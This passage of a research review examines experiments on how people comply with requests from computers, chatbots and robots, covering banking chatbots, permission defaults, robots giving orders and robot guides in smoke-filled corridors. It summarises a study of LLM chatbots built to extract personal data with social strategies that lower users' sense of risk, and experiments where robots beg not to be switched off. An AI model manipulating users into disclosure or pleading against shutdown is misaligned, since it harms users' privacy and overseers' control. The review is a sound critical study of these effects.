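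Unlike the photocopier study, a laboratory experiment can assign the size of the favour at random. When a computer makes the request, no stranger is waiting for an answer, so embarrassment in front of another person is a less likely explanation for compliance.

The result still needs to be replicated. Nine versions divide the participants into small groups, and the crucial question is whether the difference between a placebic reason and no reason changes with the size of the request. Detecting such an interaction generally takes far more people than detecting a simple difference. Folkes's failure to reproduce the original pattern in requests between people is another reason for caution. The data can also be consistent with the motivational account without excluding a mixed one, in which people have limited attention and also decide where to direct it.

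It is also hard to call unmotivated people mindless, because someone who reasons that a two-minute task is not worth a minute's deliberation has made a sensible decision about how much to think. But this does not explain why a placebic reason works better than no reason, since a person who agrees because the task is short would also agree to the plain request. Something about the form of the sentence must have helped, either by triggering a script or by serving as a heuristic cue.

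Liang and colleagues also measured whether people felt obligated to the computer, how much they liked it, and their mood, since these feelings might explain why people do favours for computers. None correlated with compliance. By contrast, Fogg and Nass had earlier found that people who stayed with the helpful computer did more for it and felt happier.

The lack of correlation is some evidence against the idea that people help a computer because they feel indebted to it. It is not decisive, because people may not recognise such a feeling or may not want to admit that they owe something to a machine. Gerritsen and colleagues mention that participants in Fogg's thesis experiment also did not report feeling beholden to the computer, although they did more favours for the helpful one. People could be following a rule of returning favours without any feeling that a questionnaire would detect.

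If the motivational account is right, it is fairly good news for Nadia. A limit on people's ability to think would be hard to remove, but someone who isn't bothering to think can start, provided the request makes clear what is at stake. A dishonest developer would then have a reason to make a large request look small.

### A chatbot with a name and a small first request

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested two cues that a company could easily add to a chatbot. They built an online-banking chatbot and had people in Germany ask it whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked whether they would fill out a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire.

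The plain version made no small talk. The humanlike version greeted people, introduced itself as Alex, spoke in the first person, asked how they were and whether they had used a chatbot before, and responded to their answers. In half of the conversations, the chatbot also used the foot-in-the-door technique, asking for a rating of one to five stars before it brought up the questionnaire.

| | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first |
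|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% agreed | 77% |
| Humanlike chatbot | 84% | 95% |

Both effects were statistically significant. Adam and colleagues write that people were almost four times as likely to comply with the humanlike chatbot, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). Without the star rating, 63 per cent of people agreed to the plain chatbot's request and 84 per cent to the humanlike one's, which is a third more people. The star rating raised agreement with the plain chatbot by 14 percentage points, close to the technique's average effect when people use it on each other.

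The foot-in-the-door result is weak because Adam and colleagues removed 22 people who had refused to give the star rating. This is the usual practice, but people who refuse a star rating will probably refuse a questionnaire too, and equally unwilling people remained in the groups that never saw a star rating.

Removing the 22 people could have changed the result. Suppose the groups with and without the star rating were about equally large before the removal. If all 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, agreement to it would have been roughly 64 per cent among everyone asked for a rating, compared with 74 per cent among those not asked. The technique would come out ahead only if at least 8 or 9 of the 22 had agreed to the questionnaire. The published rates exclude customers who leave at the first request, but a bank that wants completed questionnaires has to count them.

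This problem affects the finding about humanlike wording much less, since both kinds of chatbot asked half of their users for a star rating. However, it is unclear which part of the wording helped. The chatbot called Alex had a longer conversation with people, seemed to understand them better, and asked for feedback to improve itself rather than the interaction in general. Any of these differences could have made people more willing.

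Adam and colleagues think the humanlike wording worked by giving people a sense of human contact, which they call social presence. People who had talked to Alex reported more of it, and it statistically accounted for much of their greater compliance. But participants rated social presence after deciding whether to answer the questionnaire. Someone who has just agreed to do a chatbot a favour may well describe the conversation as warmer, so the influence could run in either direction.

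The experiment does little to show that people complied without thinking. Of the 308 people who started, the team removed 97 for failing a check, which asked whether the chatbot had given its name or asked how they were, and whether it had requested feedback twice. The remaining participants had all remembered these cues correctly, which makes them poorly suited to a test of mindless compliance. All the participants also knew that they were dealing with a chatbot. Adam and colleagues therefore advise companies to tell customers when they are using one, because pretending that a person is typing seems unnecessary.

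Compliance here meant clicking "Yes". Whichever option people chose, the conversation then ended and they went on to the experimenters' own questions. As with the door-in-the-face technique, people who agree may not follow through, and Adam and colleagues themselves recommend testing whether users do what they have promised.

### Defaults and reasons in a permission request

Permission forms, unlike spoken requests, can include a box that is already ticked. Anaraky, Knijnenburg and Risius (2020), in *Exacerbating Mindless Compliance*, studied this with a Facebook application that offered to tag people in photos automatically, adding their names so that others could find them. The 1,084 participants were each paid $1.30. They logged in with their own Facebook accounts, so they had reason to believe that real photos were involved.

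To make sure they understood the application, participants first answered questions about how it worked, practised tagging on four sample photos and checked a set of tags that were all correct. The application then claimed to have found between 5 and 15 photos of the participant with each of three friends they had named. It offered to tag the participant in each friend's photos and each friend in the participant's, which made six decisions. Anaraky and colleagues varied both the wording of the checkbox and whether it started out ticked.

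| Checkbox as it first appeared | Result if the person changed nothing |
|---|---|
| Ticked: "Automatically tag me in those photos" | Tagged |
| Empty: "Automatically tag me in those photos" | Not tagged |
| Ticked: "Do NOT automatically tag me in those photos" | Not tagged |
| Empty: "Do NOT automatically tag me in those photos" | Tagged |

People agreed to 19 per cent of the tags when both the wording and the default favoured refusing, and to 49 per cent when both favoured agreeing. The wording and the default had separate effects, which added together. This is the most solid result in this group of experiments, because the study had more than a thousand participants and the decision seemed real. It fits two earlier studies cited by Anaraky and colleagues, in which pre-ticked boxes and positive wording got more people to accept newsletters and notices about surveys.

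Some participants also saw a note beside the box with a reason to tag (it would strengthen the friendship), a reason not to (the photos might embarrass the friend in front of parents or a boss), or a statement that 97 per cent or 3 per cent of other participants had chosen to tag. If people were reading and weighing these notes, a warning should have made them less willing to leave a pre-ticked box ticked.

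Anaraky and colleagues found instead that any note seemed to strengthen the default. Compared with no note, a reason beside the box made the default's effect on the odds of tagging about 2.8 times as strong, and a statement about other participants made it about 2.1 times as strong. The direction of the note did not significantly change this effect. They concluded that people treat the presence of a reason as support for whatever the form has already selected, much as Langer's subjects seemed to accept a reason without examining it. If that is right, laws that require companies to explain their privacy settings could make people less careful.

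That would be an important finding, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for defaults. The finding depends on the fifth of the participants who saw no note. The default had almost no effect on them, which is strange because defaults work reliably elsewhere. Given the reported figures, the true effect in this group could have been anything from a slight reversal to more than a doubling of the odds, and a doubling would be close to the average for the whole experiment. The notes may have strengthened the default, or the comparison group may have shown an unusually weak default effect by chance.

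The results also do not show that people ignored what the notes said. Participants who read that 97 per cent of others had agreed were somewhat more willing to tag than those who read that 3 per cent had, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The estimate for the notes giving reasons for or against tagging is so imprecise that the friendly note could have raised the odds of agreeing by as much as 80 per cent compared with the warning.

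Anaraky and colleagues call compliance "mindless" when it depends on the default or the wording rather than on a deliberate weighing of risks and benefits. But they acknowledge that researchers have also explained defaults as implied advice, since people can read a ticked box as a recommendation from whoever made the form. Someone who follows that advice is relying on a cue but may still have thought about it. The advice is a poor guide when the company benefits from the choice.

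In a study closer to Nadia's situation, which Anaraky and colleagues cite, Ju and colleagues (2019) found that people were more willing to grant permissions to a mobile app when they had read more about its benefits or learned that other users shared more data than they did. Reading about benefits could persuade a person who is thinking carefully.

### Chatbots that ask for personal information

In the experiments so far, people answered a fixed request. A language model can instead hold a conversation, adapt to what a person has said and return to a question later. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues built chatbots designed to draw personal information out of users, and compared them with benign ones. The study was a randomised controlled trial with 502 participants, according to AlphaGalileo, a research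 news service.

The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than the benign ones. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports up to 12.5 times as much. This figure is a maximum, not an average, and the ratio can become very large when the benign chatbot obtains almost no information.

The comparison between malicious and benign chatbots cannot by itself show that people were responding to a heuristic cue. A chatbot designed to collect information can collect more just by asking for more. People often answer questions about things they would never have brought up themselves, and their answers need not be automatic.

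Comparing the malicious chatbots with each other is more useful for that purpose, because they had the same goal but used different strategies. Zhan and colleagues found that strategies drawing on the social nature of privacy were the most effective and also minimized people's sense of risk. This fits the idea that people share information partly according to the rules of a relationship, in which people tend to answer one confidence with another and a refusal can seem cold. The low sense of risk also suggests that these strategies differed from simple pestering, which would probably make people more suspicious.

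The low sense of risk is the most worrying part because, in the motivational account, people start to examine a request when they see that it matters. A chatbot that gets more information while seeming less risky removes the signal that would have prompted them to think. The amount participants disclosed doesn't show whether they failed to think or thought and reached the wrong conclusion.

These chatbots were following instructions to extract information, so their success shows only what is possible. The result also concerns disclosure, not injury. A participant who tells a research chatbot where she lives loses some control over that information but suffers little if the researchers handle it properly, whereas telling a criminal's chatbot could lead to a burglary.

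### Small requests from willing participants

None of these machines asked for money, and most asked for very little. In 1997, people did less than a minute of extra work for the helpful computer. The banking chatbot asked people to click to agree to spend a few more minutes, and the Facebook application asked for permission to label a handful of photos. Giving away personal information is more serious, since nobody can take it back, but typing a sentence about oneself takes hardly any effort.

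The settings also encouraged agreement. Gerritsen and colleagues told their students, many of whom were earning course credit, that they would be helping to design new software and that taking part would make it more useful. When the computer asked for help with its colour program, ranking colours was a reasonable way of doing what they had come to do. The banking customers had volunteered for a study and were unlikely to be surprised by a request for feedback. These participants may have been complying with the experimenters who wrote the program as much as with the program itself, whereas someone using a chatbot at home has not agreed to help researchers.

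In a pilot study, Anaraky and colleagues unintentionally tested a request with higher stakes. Their application offered to tag participants in all their friends' photos and to tag all their friends in the participants' own photos. None of the 50 people agreed, whatever the wording, the default or the note beside the box, and those who found tagging already selected switched it off. With so few people, the true rate could have been as high as about 6 per cent, still far below the 19 to 49 per cent who later agreed to a smaller version of the request.

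Agreeing took no more effort in the pilot than in the main study, since participants only had to set a checkbox or leave it alone. But the consequences were larger in the pilot, and people noticed them. Nadia's permission box is similar because one tap can share two phone numbers or two thousand. However, the pilot's participants had just answered questions about what the application did and practised using it, which few chatbots require before showing the Allow button.

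## Experiments in which a robot asks or gives orders

A robot shares a room with the person it deals with, so researchers can have it make requests that would be impossible on a screen, such as asking someone to open a locked door. Some requests placed no burden on participants, while others meant up to 80 minutes of boredom or doing something that looked dangerous or cruel. In several of these studies, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, a method roboticists call Wizard of Oz.

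### Small favours

In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) used a robot that looked like furniture, a service table on wheels. It met 44 students at Reichman University in Israel, one at a time. Each student first did a ten-minute colour-naming test. A researcher then announced that the experiment was over and left to fetch the approval for the student's course credit. While the student waited, the table rolled in and stopped about a metre from the armchair, carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions. It didn't speak. The student could submit the answers and stop after every 25 questions.

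The table was 95 centimetres tall for half of the students and 132 centimetres tall for the other half. People tend to comply more with taller people, so if they responded to robots in the same way, students should have complied more with the tall table. Similar numbers of students picked up the tablet in both groups (17 of 22 with the short table, 15 of 22 with the tall one), but those with the short table answered 133 questions on average, compared with 81 for those with the tall one.

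Faber and colleagues treat the difference as significant. However, after adjusting for the students' age and height, they report F(1, 40) = 4.00, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.052. The effect of the table's height may well be due to chance.

After a researcher had told them they were finished, 32 of 44 people volunteered to do a tedious task for a robotic table carrying a tablet. In interviews, they said they had wanted to help or were curious, and they did not attribute their decision to the robot's height or other features. They were also waiting for their credit with nothing else to do. The experiment had no comparison group that found the tablet on an ordinary table or received it from a person, so it can't show whether the robot affected how many people volunteered.

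Leaving a machine switched on takes even less effort than answering questions. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week with the robot and played a question-and-answer game with it. A researcher in another room then said over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time, and that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of the participants, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

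| | Left the robot on | Switched it off or tried to |
|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 of 43 (30%) | 30 of 43 (70%) |
| Robot said nothing | 1 of 42 (2%) | 41 of 42 (98%) |

Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned whether the robot objected to being switched off and kept everything else the same, so their experiment is good evidence that a robot's words can change what people do. However, most people who heard the objection still switched the robot off.

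The robot's manner had less effect than its plea. It joked and talked about its birthday with some participants and kept to the task with others. The friendly version did not significantly increase the number who left it on. Adam and colleagues, however, had found that humanlike small talk made people more willing to answer a chatbot's questionnaire. The robot study may have been too small to detect an effect of that size.

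The participants don't seem to have been responding automatically. Those who switched off a silent robot took about 5 seconds to do so, and those who switched off one that objected took about 10. The longest average delay, 14 seconds, came when a purely businesslike robot suddenly begged, which suggests that people were trying to make sense of its behavior. Of the 14 who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they didn't want to act against its will, and two said they were afraid of doing something wrong.

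Participants were also unsure what the researcher wanted. Horstmann and colleagues asked them to rate the sentence about switching off the robot from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), and the average answer was 2.9. Some of the people who left the robot on may therefore have thought they were going against the researcher's wishes.

### Requests that contradict a person

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students in Hungary to switch off a Nao robot after finishing a task with it. For most of the students, the task involved guiding the robot across a board of picture tiles. When a student was about to switch it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." A third of the students (35) did not switch it off.

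Fewer than 35 people took the robot's side, because that count includes people who told the researcher that they didn't know what to do. The researcher assured them that switching the robot off would not harm it, and everyone eventually switched it off. A student who hears two conflicting instructions and checks with the person in charge is acting sensibly, and not obviously obeying the robot. Őrsi and colleagues also had no group with a silent robot. In the German experiment only one person in 42 left a silent robot on, so the plea probably caused most of the hesitation, but the two experiments were done in different laboratories with different instructions.

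Őrsi and colleagues had expected students who worked with the robot as equals to give in more often than students who supervised it. They found no detectable difference between the groups. The rates were 34 per cent for students who worked as equals, 29 per cent for supervisors and 36 per cent for those who had only talked with the robot. They also report that people with more negative attitudes to robots were more likely to switch it off. However, that result comes from a statistical model they chose after trying several, and a direct comparison between people who switched the robot off and people who didn't showed no significant difference in attitudes.

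The same model linked leaving the robot on with tension and discomfort. The students rated these feelings afterwards, so their decision could have influenced the ratings. But one would expect this link if people can find it awkward to refuse a robot, as they do with a person. That weakens the argument that people will do fewer favours for machines because machines have no feelings to hurt.

Briggs and Scheutz, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, studied a similar conflict and did include a comparison in which the robot didn't protest. People's task was to order a Nao robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had just built and said it was proud of. The robot's protests and displays of distress could dissuade people from completing the task.

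People usually follow a firm human instruction over a robot's request, though. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Christoph Bartneck and others in which every participant switched off a robot after playing a game with it, and every participant destroyed a small robot with a hammer when told to. In the game experiment, people hesitated about three times as long if the robot had been agreeable and intelligent. None of those experiments was designed to measure the effect of a plea, so they are better evidence that people obey researchers than that they disregard robots' requests.

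### Orders to keep working

*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports a University of Manitoba experiment on whether people would obey a robot that told them to continue a tedious task. Two members of the team describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants sat at a computer and changed file names from .jpg to .png, supposedly to provide data for a machine learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough.

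Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half under a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Anyone who tried to quit heard up to four increasingly insistent replies, starting with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended if the person still insisted on quitting after the last reply, or otherwise after 80 minutes.

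Eighty-six per cent of those working under the man kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent of those working under the robot. The groups were small. If they were nearly equal in size, the smallest numbers that fit these percentages are 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13, and Fisher's exact test on those gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.046. *Aye, robot* (2014), an article in the university's magazine, UM Today, reported that the study suggested people obey robots as predictably as they obey humans. But Cormier and colleagues concluded that people were less obedient to their robot than to a person.

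People argued with the robot, proposed compromises and reminded it that they were allowed to leave, but many then went back to renaming files. They knowingly complied against their own judgement, which is quite different from the mindlessness that Langer described. The team had expected people to ignore the robot, but 46 per cent obeyed it.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, compared supervisors of different shapes on the same task.

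| Supervisor | Kept going for the full 80 minutes |
|---|---|
| Human | 86% |
| Small humanoid robot | 46% |
| Disc-shaped robot of the kind that vacuums floors | 38% |
| Computer server with lights and sounds | 50% |

The study found no effect of the robot's body on obedience. The groups were so small that we can infer almost nothing from the gap between 38 and 50 per cent, but a childlike face and voice were clearly not needed for participants to obey. The percentages for the human and the humanoid robot are identical to those from 2013, so they probably describe the same participants and should not count as a second confirmation.

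Other teams have repeated the comparison. Haring and colleagues (2019) had people search blurry radar images for hostile targets, with a coach who encouraged them to continue when they wanted to stop. People carried on for about 28 minutes under a human coach, and for about 10 or 11 minutes under two kinds of robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, replicated and extended the earlier studies and also found significant obedience to a humanoid robot. Many people will probably obey a robot that tells them to do dull work, but more will obey a person.

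### A robot in Milgram's experiment

The replies used at Manitoba imitate those in Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience at Yale University in the 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were taking part in research on learning. Each volunteer played a teacher and had to give a learner in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer, making each shock stronger than the last. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When the teacher wanted to stop, an experimenter in a lab coat gave increasingly firm instructions to go on. In one version, 26 of 40 people continued to the strongest shock, two steps past the label "Danger: severe shock", according to the British magazine The Psychologist.

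Researchers can no longer put people through the whole procedure. According to the news service Science in Poland, such studies may now go no higher than 150 volts (ten buttons), and researchers must look after participants' mental state afterwards.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used this shortened version with either a professor or a humanoid robot giving the orders. They tested 20 people with each and screened out anyone who might know how Milgram's experiment worked. In each group, 90 per cent pressed all ten buttons.

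Grzyb and colleagues concluded that the type of authority made no difference, but 20 people in each group is too few to establish that. The true rates of obedience could still differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Doliński and colleagues had also found 90 per cent obedience in an earlier Polish study with a human experimenter, so the procedure leaves little room for obedience to rise. A much weaker authority might produce nearly the same rate.

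This result is still hard to reconcile with the one from Manitoba, where about half as many people kept going for the robot as for the man. The difference may lie in the task. Renaming files gives people 80 minutes to get fed up, whereas pressing ten buttons is soon over, and each shock is only slightly stronger than the one before. People may also find it hard to believe that a university would let a robot order real electric shocks. If they guessed that nobody was being hurt, they had little reason to resist either experimenter.

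Őrsi and colleagues mention an experiment by Aroyo and colleagues in which a robot built to resemble a famous person gave unethical instructions. Most participants hesitated but obeyed. Here too, people noticed something was wrong before they complied, so inattention doesn't explain their obedience.

### Apparent danger and locked doors

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot that had just proved unreliable. The robot guided each of 26 people to a meeting room, navigating badly with half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing towards a different exit from the one they had entered through.

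All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the researchers made the robot's failures more obvious. In one, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

These results are alarming because obeying a faulty robot in a real fire could kill someone, but they may exaggerate how willing people would be to do so. The participants knew they were in a study and had first followed the robot because the researchers wanted them to. A robot apparently built for emergencies might also be leading people to a better exit, and someone standing in smoke has little time to check. There was no human guide for comparison, and people might have followed a lost security guard just as readily.

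Calling the behaviour "overtrust" also assumes that people comply because they trust the robot. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, point out that researchers often interpret compliance with a robot as trust, even though participants tend to agree to requests. Someone in the smoke could doubt the robot and still follow it because they have no better idea.

Booth and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a robot outside a student residence at Harvard University, where the doors open only to people with access, and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Among people on their own, 19 per cent did so. When the robot appeared to be delivering food for a fictitious company, 76 per cent let it in. Groups let it in 71 per cent of the time even without the delivery disguise. Each figure comes from about twenty cases or fewer, but the gap between 19 and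 76 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

The food delivery is an example of a heuristic cue. Somebody carrying food to a residence has a familiar reason to be there, and the box of food gave the robot the same apparent reason, though it proved nothing. However, some of the people who opened the door had thought about the risk. Among those who told the researchers that the robot might have been a bomb threat, 87 per cent had let it in. They had seen a good reason to keep it out, but presumably decided that a bomb was very unlikely.

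In another field study, *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams had a large robot act as a guard at the exit of a building. It gave instructions with arm movements and changes of tone. About 60 per cent of people complied, although nobody had told them it had any authority. Those who complied rated it as less aggressive than those who did not. People may have obeyed because the robot seemed harmless, or judged it more kindly once they had decided to obey.

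### Whether people obey the robot or the researchers

Most of these participants had come to a university, signed a consent form and met a researcher before they met the robot. Perhaps they were obeying the researcher or the university rather than the robot. The Manitoba team itself wrote that people may have deflected the authority role from the robot to a person, in a passage of its paper quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

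The participants' later comments give this reading some support. Some of those who renamed files for the Nao carried on even though they thought it might be broken. They had little reason to obey a broken robot for its own sake, but good reason to keep producing data that the researchers had said they needed. The students who answered questions for the rolling table often said that they just wanted to help, and filling in a questionnaire in a research laboratory helps the people who run it.

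The human comparison at Manitoba doesn't show whether the robot itself contributed to people's obedience. Like the robot, the actor in the lab coat had no claim on anyone's time except through the university. The university stood behind both supervisors, yet people obeyed the man far more often, so it must matter who delivers the order. But this shows only that the robot was less effective than the man. To find out whether the robot had any effect, the experiment would have needed one group who received the same four replies on a printed card and another whom nobody urged to stay. If 46 per cent of the people in those groups had also worked for 80 minutes, the robot would have added nothing.

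Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared a robot that seemed to act on its own with one that a person was operating by remote control, and found no effect on obedience. The mouthpiece reading predicts this result, since on that reading a person was in charge in both cases. But the same result would be expected if people respond to what a robot does without considering who is behind it.

Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which Saunderson and Nejat had Pepper, a social robot, try to influence 32 people's answers in tests of attention and memory. For half of the participants, the robot was in charge and controlled the rewards and penalties. For the others, a human was in charge and the robot was an assistant. People accepted more of the robot's suggestions when it was an assistant. A robot may therefore be more persuasive when backed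 by a human's authority than when it has its own, although people may simply resent a machine that can penalize them.

The robot's influence is easier to separate from the researchers' when an experiment changes something about the robot but keeps the researchers' wishes the same. Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had a robot give people the unusual instruction to throw books into a bin, either in person or over video. More people complied when the robot was in the room. The same university ran both versions, so its authority can't explain the difference. Horstmann and colleagues' experiment has the same strength, since the researcher said exactly the same thing whether or not the robot went on to beg.

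Őrsi and colleagues went further by having the robot's plea conflict with the researcher's instruction. Someone who leaves a robot on after a researcher has said to switch it off can't be obeying that instruction. But a student who hears a robot beg in a psychology experiment could easily conclude that the researchers scripted the plea and hoped to see compassion. Pleasing the researchers isn't among the reasons Horstmann and colleagues list for leaving the robot on, although people might not notice such a motive or want to admit it.

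The best remedy is to keep people from knowing that they are in an experiment, as Booth and colleagues did at Harvard, where no researcher had asked the passers-by for anything. On a campus, though, people could still have assumed that the robot was a student project and therefore safe. A stricter test would use a robot with an unknown company's logo outside an ordinary block of flats.

On balance, the idea that people comply because the robot speaks for the researchers explains the orders better than the pleas. A Nao that tells people to continue because the experiment requires it is openly passing on the researchers' wishes, and much of the obedience at Manitoba and in the Milgram procedure was probably obedience to the researchers. A robot that begs to stay switched on is asking for something the researchers have not requested. The experiment with a silent comparison group shows that such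 pleas can also work, though only on a minority of people, who lost nothing by complying.

Even if people obey only the institution behind a robot, the practical risk remains. Outside laboratories, machines usually make requests on behalf of a person or organization, and the people they ask often can't check which one. The delivery company in Booth and colleagues' experiment, for example, did not exist. If Nadia's permission box carried her employer's logo, she might tap Allow out of respect for her employer, and she would be just as likely to do so if someone else had copied the logo.

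## Theories of why people respond socially to machines, and the tests of them

People worked harder for a helpful computer and hesitated to switch off a robot that begged them not to, though presumably few thought the machine was a person. Researchers have offered several explanations. These differ on whether a machine gains influence by seeming human or by seeming like a machine, so they lead to opposite advice on how to design a persuasive machine, whether for legitimate use or for fraud.

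| Explanation | What the person is doing | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless scripts | Following a social routine set off by a cue | People respond socially while denying it, and do so more when distracted |
| Sincere anthropomorphism | Believing that the machine has human qualities | Only people who hold the belief respond |
| Addressing the programmer | Responding to the person behind the machine | Telling people that they are dealing with the programmer changes nothing |
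| Machine heuristic | Applying a rule of thumb about machines | The machine has most influence when it seems least human |
| Construal level | Treating the machine as a tool with no goals of its own | Messages about how to do something work better than messages about why |

### Social scripts without belief

Nass and Moon based their argument on a series of experiments, many of which tested a finding about how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) recounts one in which people thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about technical subjects. In another experiment, people thought a television set presented as a specialist showed better programmes than one presented as a generalist. Nass and Moon called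 this a premature cognitive commitment, meaning that people settle on an interpretation early and don't revisit it.

The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested politeness. People tend to give a kinder answer to a teacher who asks "How did I do?" than to someone else who asks about the teacher. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes how Nass's team recreated this situation with a computer. The computer gave students facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the one in the other room.

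The computer had few humanlike features. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" and expressed no emotion. The students used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs, so ignorance of what a computer is can't explain their politeness.

Nass and Moon argued by elimination that people respond socially to machines out of mindlessness. They rejected anthropomorphism, which they defined as a thoughtful, sincere belief that an object has human characteristics, because participants in these experiments denied holding such a belief. They also rejected the idea that people respond socially on purpose, for example because they have the programmer in mind. They concluded that a few cues, such as words on a screen and a role usually filled by a person, set off a social script before people consider whether it applies.

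This elimination is less conclusive than it looks. People may deny being polite to a computer because admitting it sounds foolish. They can also respond to something they know is not a person while thinking hard about it, as when they cry at a film while following the plot closely. Nass and Moon also admitted that their account "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". Langer and her co-authors left the same gap in their reply to Folkes.

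### The programmer behind the machine

People may respond socially to a computer because they are thinking of the person who programmed it. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this idea in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. They gave all participants the same session with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the software's programmer. If people think of the programmer anyway, the two groups should have responded alike, but they responded differently. A second experiment replaced the programmer with an imagined person elsewhere on the network, and the groups differed again.

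The politeness experiment supports the same conclusion. Both computers ran the same team's software, so a student worried about the programmer had equal reason to be kind on either one.

Sundar and Nass's results are strong evidence against the idea that a computer is merely a stand-in for its programmer, but they don't show that the people behind a machine never matter. Telling people that they are dealing with a programmer may lead them to expect that a particular person will read their answers. Normally, people may have only a vague sense that somebody made the machine, and that could still affect them. The robots that gave orders probably owed much of their authority to the researchers.

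### Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism

Nass and Moon defined anthropomorphism as a thoughtful belief, which left out people who treat a machine as humanlike without noticing. Kim and Sundar (2012) tried to measure mindful anthropomorphism by asking people outright how humanlike a website was, and mindless anthropomorphism by asking how well the site fitted words that usually describe people, such as "friendly" and "sociable". They concluded that the response was mindless, because people used such words without sincerely regarding the site as human.

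The second measure probably does not detect mindlessness, because people call software "friendly" to mean that it is easy to use, and choosing a number on a scale is a deliberate act. *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, describes the findings on which kind of anthropomorphism drives people's responses as mixed.

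Lombard and Xu proposed that each of the two explanations applies to different machines. Any one of what they call primary cues is enough to make a machine seem like a social being. These cues include a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape. Secondary cues, such as size, movement, a synthetic-sounding voice and the use of language, have a weaker effect. A machine with several primary cues should provoke a mindless, nearly involuntary response. When a machine has few cues, as with a car whose owner has named it, the person has to attribute human qualities to it deliberately.

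The proposal can accommodate evidence against each of the older accounts. Lombard and Xu cite a study in which people laughed when a robot greeted them, apparently because they noticed that the situation was odd. In another, people showed different personalities to chatbots than to other people. Neither result looks like people following a script without noticing. Lee (2010) found that adding cartoon characters to a computer made it more likeable and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective, which is evidence against sincere anthropomorphism.

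However, the proposal gives no clear prediction for text-only chatbots, the machines that now matter most. Such a chatbot has no face, voice or body, and Lombard and Xu class language as a secondary cue, so Nadia's chatbot should have a weak effect on her. But Lombard and Xu also hold that a machine's ability to respond to its user should be enough on its own to provoke social responses. A chatbot responds to every message, so its effect on her should be strong.

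It is also unclear what evidence would refute the theory. If a study finds that people treat machines differently from humans, Lombard and Xu reply that people also treat children, strangers and friends differently, so a different response can still be social. This is true, but a prediction about compliance has to state which requests people will grant, and from whom.

### Influence from seeming like a machine

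S. Shyam Sundar, Nass's partner in the programmer experiments, later proposed an account that does not depend on machines resembling people. Liao and Sundar summarise his MAIN model, named after four features of an interface: modality (such as pictures or sound), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each gives users cues that they interpret by rules of thumb. For example, they take pictures as a sign that something is real, other users' endorsements as a sign that it is good, and a large number of links as a sign that it is thorough. Sundar listed 29 such rules.

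The machine heuristic is the rule that matters most for requests. If people believe that machines are accurate and keep secrets, reminders that they are dealing with a machine should make them more willing to hand over information. A name, a face and small talk should make them less willing, because these bring to mind a person who might gossip or make mistakes. A machine should therefore have the most influence when it seems least human, provided that the request depends on something machines are supposed to be good at. Theories based on social cues predict instead that a humanlike machine will have more influence.

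Sundar and Kim (2019) tested the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are secure and trustworthy, with 160 people who were booking flights. People were more willing to reveal their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who held the belief more strongly disclosed more to the machine, but not to the human. General trust is unlikely to explain this difference, because generally trusting people would have disclosed more to both agents. However, Sundar and Kim measured the belief instead of assigning it, so the stronger believers may also have differed in other ways, such as experience with online booking.

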